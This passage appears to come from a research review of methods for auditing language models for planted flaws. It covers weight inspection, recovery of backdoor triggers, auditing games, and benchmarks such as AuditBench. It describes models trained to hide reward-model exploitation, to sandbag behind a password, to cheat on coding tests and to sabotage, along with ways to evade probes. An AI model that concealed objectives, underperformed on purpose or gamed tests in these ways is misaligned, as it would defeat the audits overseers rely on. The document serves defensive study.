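Each column of *V* is a direction in which the final vector can point. The matching number in *S*, the singular value, measures how strongly the matrix responds to that direction, and the matching column of *U* gives each token's share of the response.

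Take a toy model with four tokens and two numbers per vector:

| Token | Row of *W* | First column of *U* | Second column of *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0 |
| dog | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0 |
| if | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| else | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 |

The first direction is (0.71, 0.71), with a singular value of 4, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with a singular value of 2. When the final vector points in the first direction, "cat" and "dog" each score 4 × 0.71, or about 2.8, while "if" and "else" score 0. The decomposition separates the animal words from the programming words without any labels.

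Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied this to three open models, listing the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions. The code is five lines long and runs in minutes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction grouped punctuation with common words such as "the" and "and", and a later one grouped software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction grouped words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long *s* that looks like an *f*, as in "Houfe" and "myfelf". Miyashita infers that Google, which keeps the model's training data secret, trained it on many digitised old documents.

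In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, several groups contained words that Miyashita considered too objectionable to print. They appeared in both the base model and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Miyashita concludes that this fine-tuning does not remove the problem, and calls on developers to make the check standard before release.

The results do not support using this analysis as a safety test. The matrix shows which words would score highly if the final vector pointed a certain way, but the earlier layers determine whether it ever points that way. A model also needs to know offensive words to translate them or recognise abuse. In Miyashita's results for Gemma, the word groups were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions, although the base version is a raw text predictor and the tuned version follows instructions. If behaviour can change that much while the matrix hardly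 changes, finding the same words in both versions of Qwen is poor evidence that safety training failed. Miyashita lists the link between these groups and the model's behaviour as an open question.

The method also has a technical weakness, because Miyashita's code takes only the highest scores for each direction and may miss the more informative end. The signs in an SVD are arbitrary, so software could just as correctly return −0.71 for "cat" and "dog" in the first column of *U*. The highest scores would then be the zeros for "if" and "else".

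The same decomposition may be more useful for finding glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically, usually because they hardly appeared in its training text. Miyashita scores each token by multiplying the size of each of its entries in *U* by the corresponding singular value and adding up the results, and treats very low scores as suspicious. In GPT-OSS-120B, this method flagged a well-known glitch token and 9,818 others, together almost 5% of the vocabulary. Nobody has measured how many of them cause trouble. A developer could reasonably spend a few minutes on such a check to clean up the vocabulary, but the result would not be a reason to release or withhold a model.

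### Recovering a backdoor's trigger

A backdoor is a better test of weight inspection because researchers can plant one and know what an auditor should find. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The poisoned versions agreed with the user whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar left the table of token vectors unchanged in all these models, which also use it as their unembedding matrix. Miyashita's check would therefore give the same result before and after the poisoning.

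Khilar's method starts from the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model with the same base, Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(trusted). For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly this difference acts on the vector *x*ₖ that the token typically produces at a given layer:

*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖.

The vectors *x*ₖ come from running the trusted base model on a few short phrases, so the suspect itself never runs. Ranking tokens by *σ* alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* among clean models:

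*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

Suppose "the" scores 10, and its clean average is 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is then 0.5. "Ledger" scores 3, but its clean average is 1 with the same standard deviation, so its *z* is 5 and it ranks higher. The method repeats this over several early layers and returns the token with the highest *z*.

That token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of roughly 360 million parameters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of 49,152 possible tokens. This is impressive because an auditor who has one word of the trigger can quickly test likely completions. The auditor also needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which a developer checking its own release could produce but an outsider often could not.

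Khilar calls the signal a correlate of the backdoor. When all the weights that the method reads were reset to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one model, the method ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. A hit therefore shows that fine-tuning affected a word unusually, but someone still has to run the model to learn what the word does. The method also fails against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the model to evade it.

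### Training a model to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to do without the trusted copy. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, the oracle, to answer questions about the weights of much smaller networks. The oracle reads each row of a weight matrix as if it were a word, with a tag identifying the matrix. The questions concern properties such as dead neurons or unusually large attention weights. The oracle was trained on about 4,400 networks. Some were normal and others had deliberate but harmless defects, but none had a backdoor. The researchers then combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

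On a test with 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, all of one type that relies on attention, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.93. On a mixture of four types the figure was 0.81. The researchers also tried a simple formula based on the attention weights. Results for each type in the mixed test, as AUROC, were:

| Backdoor | Simple formula | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
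| The same, trained to look normal to simple formulas | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, trained in much more weakly | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in the last position, largely bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The formula did slightly better than the oracle on the backdoor it suited, but no better than guessing on two of the others. The oracle was more consistent, which matters to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect. But at the threshold where it caught 94% of the first type, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 1 network in 100 had a backdoor, only about 1 flagged network in 22 would have one.

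The target networks had a single layer and about 2,000 parameters, not counting their token vectors. Kabra and colleagues estimate that feeding all the weights into the oracle takes too much compute beyond a few million parameters, but they did not test it on networks anywhere near that size.

An earlier stage of the project suggests another limit. The researchers first tried to teach the language model to calculate a target network's output from its weights. When the model had to work through a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could have reached while ignoring that block's weights. It reached 99% only when ordinary code handled the steps between matrix multiplications. The backdoor detector avoids this difficulty because it answers questions about general statistics of the weights and doesn't have to work out what the network does.

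### Frontier models reading raw weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the raw weights of small networks and identify what the networks did, with no special training for the task. At the Alan Turing Institute in London, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated and extended the work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). In 12 of 12 attempts, Astra named the game that a network had learned to play, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

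Most of the information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board, and a person could see much the same thing in a simple heatmap. Given a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game but misidentified which action hits a mole, and an audit would look for that kind of behaviour in a network.

The researchers then gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, as text files. It could open the files but not run code. They told it that one model was poisoned and asked which. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from extra training at the end. Guessing would produce at least 7 correct answers out of 10 about 17% of the time, so the 7 of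 10 result is only weak evidence that Astra could tell those models apart.

Goworek and colleagues think the gap comes from how much each poisoned model differed from the clean one. The model poisoned late was the clean model plus small changes spread over all its weights, and Astra could rarely tell which of the two had come later. The other poisoned model had trained separately from the start, so its weights were very different. The gibberish it was trained to produce also included special tokens that normal text almost never uses, so training had changed their vectors, whereas in the clean model those vectors still looked like random starting values. Astra noticed this every time but wrongly took those tokens for the trigger. A backdoor that produced ordinary words might not have left this clue.

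Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour in either case. A further test used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases when that adapter made the model lie or run a scam, but it did no better than chance with backdoored adapters. Even when it succeeded, it had information that a release auditor wouldn't have, namely that exactly one of the two candidates was bad.

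Forbidding code made this a purer test of reading weights, but it is an odd restriction for a practical audit. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested reading weights and running code separately. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted relationships such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Astra had to explain what each network computed. With the weights in its prompt and no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it still found the simple threshold in all three runs, but found an interaction between two values in only one of three.

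With a calculation tool, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did just as well in the runs where the tool returned only the network's predictions, not its weights. Astra also identified women farmers over 65 as a group of patients whose deaths the training data under-recorded. It did so in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. A short script found nearly the same group in under a second, but Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what kind of group to look for.

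This is good evidence that seeing the weights helps little without the means to compute with them. It doesn't show that queries alone are enough for a language model. These networks had at most 20 inputs, and the planted relationships affected ordinary patients, so a program could find them by trying many cases. A backdoor in a language model may respond to only one phrase, and there are more possible prompts than anyone could try. Computing with the weights can help there, as in Khilar's results, where a fixed formula recovered words from triggers that no tester had typed.

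### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

The best-known recent backdoor scanner needs the weights, but it also runs the model, so it falls outside this class. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts a model with the special tokens that normally mark out a conversation, which can make the model repeat some of those examples (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). It then cuts the output into short strings and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its reply much more predictable.

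The scanner needs no training data and no prior knowledge of the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, much closer to practical sizes than the models in most weights-only work. But with only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

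Microsoft warns that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct and that the scanner may miss some other kinds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the scanner's first step, memorisation, on one model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. If the trigger never appears in these texts, the scanner's later steps have nothing to test.

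The defence in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares weights and then examines activations and outputs. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks detection methods and reports that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovers the backdoor itself.

### Results at the size of released models

Miyashita's study of GPT-OSS-120B is the only weights-only result above from a large released model, and its method grouped words without testing behaviour. The researchers who planted a backdoor or another flaw for an auditor to find all used networks with fewer than a billion parameters, often far fewer. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works much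 better on smaller models than on large, complex ones.

More computing power may not solve this completely. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors that no efficient auditor could detect from the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control, and Khilar cites a theoretical argument that an auditor can reconstruct backdoors planted that way. The proofs therefore rule out a general guarantee, but checking the weights could still be useful against data poisoning, which is the more common threat.

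Developers also worry about problems that nobody planted, such as a model that lies or cheats because of something in its ordinary training. In these cases there may be no trigger word to recover and no clean copy to compare against. The closest test here used lying and scamming adapters on a model of 0.8 billion parameters. Astra often picked the faulty one of two but could not describe what was wrong with it.

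## Blind audits of a model with a planted secret

In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can score the auditors, which nobody can do for the unknown flaws of a real release. The auditors' task is harder than the one GPT-6 Astra had with its pairs of adapters, because they have to describe the flaw, and in some games the model may not have one.

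### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train assistants using a **reward model**, a model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving better answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so.

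Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model's training text included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could cause harm, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model was trained to act on 47 of these biases in its answers to users and to conceal that it was doing so.

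Auditors had to do more than notice the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. They had to work out that the habits had a single cause, which was that the model was doing what it believed reward models would score highly. Three of the four human teams did.

This result was encouraging for auditing, but it only weakly supports inspecting models without their training data, because success relied on access to that data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the documents that had caused it. An outside auditor would seldom have those documents. If nobody planted the flaw, the data that caused it might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

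### AI agents in place of the teams

A human team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know its secret. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts. This let the researchers measure how much each tool changed how often the agents found the secret.

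The researchers' investigator agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate how well the agents would do on other models, since the researchers had used this auditing game to develop them.

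Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and training-data search. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in that study helped only if its own training text included the invented documents. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model but failed with one trained on other text, so an SAE would have been little help to an auditor without that data. An SAE learns features for concepts that come up often in its training text and may have none for a rare one. An SAE trained on the invented documents may therefore be little more than a complicated way to search them.

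### The same game without the training data

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with an NLA, the pair of models that describes activations in words. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. Their auditing agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent could always question the audited model. In different runs the researchers also gave it the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these. They asked it for the root cause of the model's misbehaviour and for as many of the resulting habits as it could find.

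Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's final reports. A report succeeded if it established that the audited model had learned that its biases were a documented phenomenon. The agent could do this by naming the Oxford study, by finding training documents that described the biases, or by showing from the activations that the model classified its own tendencies as reward-model biases.

Anthropic reports that agents that could not search the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA. Without it, they won less than 3% of the time, even if they had other interpretability tools. The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition.

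Giving the agents more data sometimes made them perform worse. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages, and they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. With only the first-stage text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA added nothing in this condition.

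In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then used the NLA to read activations throughout the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions identified the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, so it mainly helped explain behaviour that ordinary conversation had already revealed.

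A win rate of 12–15% is low for a single audit, but a developer can run an agent many times. If each run had a 13% chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. The developer would then have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. Bricken and colleagues' results suggest how much this lowers the success rate, since pooling many agents with a similar individual win rate raised it only to 42%. The two studies used different auditor models and different software, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

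### The copied model and the adjusted grader

The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but both of its halves started as copies of a model that was. When it mentioned reward-model biases, the activation might have contained that idea, or the verbalizer might have detected the unnecessary chocolate and supplied the explanation from knowledge in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that was latent in the audited model, which is compatible with either source.

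The difference between the two explanations hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned something incriminating, since the auditor has the weights and can copy them. It matters more for deciding whether the model was using the idea when it wrote the recipe. Comparing the results with those from an NLA that started from a clean copy of Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two explanations.

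The researchers also had prior evidence about which layer to read. They read activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The second caveat is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rule. They started from the grader of the 2025 study and found that it gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from inside the model. They added a clause to credit such evidence, graded 22 reports by hand, and adjusted the rule until the grader agreed with their grades. They then froze the rule and applied it to every run.

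The change was reasonable because an agent with no access to training data can't cite any, so the old rule made it hard to win in the condition the researchers wanted to test. The new clause was also open to agents with an SAE, which still didn't win. But it rewards the kind of evidence an NLA produces, and the people who decided what should count had also built the NLA. The gap between under 3% and 12–15% is good evidence that the NLA gave agents information the other tools didn't, but its exact size depends on a judgement about what counts as finding the secret.

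### J-lens readings of two misaligned models

The J-lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make a model say, gives some independent support for the NLA result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the same reward-pleasing model at the start of its answers. The prompts were ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that bring out one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared when they applied the J-lens to a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the misaligned model.

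The J-lens multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix, so it can't infer an explanation from a recipe as a verbalizer might. Its results make it more likely that the idea was in the activations. They don't show that an auditor would have found the idea, because the researchers already knew which two words to count. In their examples, those two words appeared in a list with words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", so an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have overlooked them.

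The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passed its tests without solving the problem. Its developers first trained it on invented documents describing such cheats, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally gave it safety training that only partly removed the misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each stage with a clean version, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten.

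One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers. The researchers made each model begin its answer with "I", then used the lens to read the activations at that word. For the clean model, the lens showed words like "code" and "request". For the other three, it showed many words about deceit, although nothing in the request suggested deceit. The same difference appeared across the 40 prompts, but not on prompts unrelated to coding.

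The words were already common after the first stage, when the model had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training then made them less common. This pattern fits a model that becomes more and then less inclined to cheat, but the first-stage result suggests that the documents alone can produce much of the signal. These words would give an auditor good reason to investigate, but they would not establish whether the model cheats.

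Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an auditing agent that had to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The agent did about as well as one with an NLA on four of the transcripts and worse on the other two. In one of those two, Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's output mentioned Russian before the message contained any obvious clue, but the J-lens's output did not. The comparison favours the NLA because earlier NLA findings supplied the correct answers. The task was also easier than a blind audit, since the agent knew which claims to check.

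### Models that underperform on purpose

In all these games, the auditors could assume that something was wrong with the model. A developer checking a model before release can't assume this, and a positive result is weak evidence if the method also flags models with nothing wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, included such models in a game about **sandbagging**, which is when a model hides what it can do. A sandbagging model could pass a test for dangerous abilities while still having them.

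*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and chose the tests they would take. A blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. Each sandbagger performed at its full level only when its input contained a hidden password, so the red team could prove that it still had the ability. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, trained to imitate the mistakes of a much smaller Llama model. The red team also gave some models strange but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

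The blue team could compare each model with the small Llama model, which it knew was not sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It had another 80 for the second, in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to the other three.

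| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only, with the same odd habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overuses double negatives and repeats multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
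| Yew | Innocent; the small Llama model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck. The team put the chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking puzzles at 75%, but it was more suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where the model was not sandbagging. The team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected a larger model to do better, though Yew was in effect the same model the team was using as its reference for a model that wasn't sandbagging. The rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates, but they don't explain why it accused the wrong models.

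Reading transcripts and trying different prompts were poor ways to identify the sandbagging models. Cedar's wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes because it had learned them from a model that wasn't sandbagging. Many prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, improved models that weren't sandbagging as much as those that were.

The probes did better. The blue team built them from activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character, as instructed. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. The blue team saw the raised scores during the game but, with some reason, didn't trust them enough to act on them. Double negatives and repeated options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had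 hoped. Maple also scored high compared with the team's small set of ordinary conversations, a false alarm that disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The probes did not detect Oak's sandbagging at all, though the team could tell from its own checks not to rely on them for that model.

The red team did this by choosing habits that it had already seen set off probes on other models. It did not train its models against probes, which the rules forbade, but a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor could.

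In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the five models, each time on one correct answer that a stronger model had written to a test question, and checked whether the score on the whole test jumped. Cedar improved so much that the team became almost certain it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking puzzles. It cleared Oak after training on other tests did not change Oak's scores. When the researchers tried the method on the puzzles after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training was probably new skill.

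False alarms also occurred when models learned a new skill from an example. A single example raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, and the reference model, which had no planted secret, gained as much on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

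After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried several methods that the blue team had not used. They ran an existing SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on both sandbaggers and found active features for hedging, refusals and programming errors. But in the original Llama, which was not a sandbagger, the strongest feature on the same tests was for refusing unethical requests, although the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor could have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remain divided over whether SAEs would have helped. They also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging and reveal the hidden ability. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tests where a model sandbagged and 1.04 times where it did not, a difference too small to be much use to an auditor.

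Concealment and decoys seem to have made the game much harder. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three innocent models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two innocent ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and two innocent models are too few to give much idea of the false-alarm rate.

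Taylor and colleagues had ten models and a single blue team, so they give no general detection rates either. They advise training a model on correct examples before measuring its abilities, because this removes underperformance whether or not it is deliberate. The training worked on both sandbagging models and required none of their original training data. However, correct examples are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research. A model that chose to sandbag might also resist the training more than one with a planted password, for instance by performing well on the training examples and continuing to underperform elsewhere. If the score rises, the developer still has to find out whether the model was hiding the ability or learned it from the training.

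## Comparisons across many models with planted behaviours

A tool that helps with one planted flaw may not help with others, so researchers need to test it on many models, with several kinds of behaviour and repeated attempts at each. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, made four versions of each, and had an AI agent try to find them with different tools.

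### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it had shown the behaviour.

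The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model trying to conceal it might not do. So the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions and another model to rewrite those answers without the admission. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half to avoid the original confessions as well, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), and these models confessed less often.

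The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten was correct. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

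Five of the tools were inspection tools: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The others worked through prompts and included the three best tools.

| Tool added to chat | What it does | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text that has no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
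| Prefilling, with a helper | The model continues an answer from supplied opening words | 51.6% |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads tests that another automated auditor has already run | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A vector pushes the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper is another model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, collects the replies and passes them to the agent. Without the helper, the three methods did no better than chat. All three require control over the raw text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, but not access to the weights or activations.

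How much the inspection tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models without KTO, the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The 46.9% includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat on this group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On transcript-trained models without KTO, the inspection tools made almost no difference. On models with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points after document training and 3.8 points after transcript training.

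Tuning may explain part of the gain even on the easiest group. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, including six of the 14 in that group and none trained with KTO. The prompting tools could have benefited in the same way, but the best of them, text completion with a helper, declined less with KTO. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models without KTO and in 82.6% with it. On the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

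One model, trained on documents without KTO, was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI but not of regulation in other fields. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. The SAE came from the original Llama model, so its training included none of the planted documents, but it probably had suitable features anyway because AI regulation is a common topic. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15. This model was one of the 12 used for development.

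No inspection tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. User sampling with a helper found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts. Neither version was trained with KTO. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried the same claim itself.

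All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient when an auditor has to tell a developer what is wrong.

### From evidence to a correct guess

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers examined their output directly but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

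Agents often failed to use a good tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, agents tended to supply opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The helper raised success mainly by doing this work for the agent.

Misleading output also drew agents away from approaches that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read the Petri transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with transcripts used their questions to test ideas from them, such as a desire for self-preservation, which the chat-only agents almost never raised.

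The agents still had difficulty turning relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. They had the same difficulty with prompting tools. Petri's summaries accurately described a model growing more and more peppy during a conversation, but the agents called it sycophancy.

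A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A more basic worry is that the benchmark's models may be easier to interpret than models with natural flaws.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a large set of examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this marks the model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 pieces of general web text and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations halfway through the layers:

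*δ*ⱼ = E[*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original)],

where *j* is one of the first five token positions. If fine-tuning had affected the model only on its own subject, this average should have contained little about that subject. Instead, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes gave a difference that translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes.

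They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, using only five prompts per model. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The improvement is large, but the method, like Khilar's search for backdoor triggers, requires the model from before the fine-tuning.

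Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Since every training example concerns baking, the model can predict these examples slightly better by representing baking all the time. When they replaced the activation along the direction of *δ* with the original model's value, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training documents, as this explanation implies it should. Two of the three models they tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

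Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant left little or no trace. A developer's main training is broad, so a tool that reads these traces may do much worse on a flaw that arose during that training. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace, but in one small Llama model it weakened the planted beliefs too.

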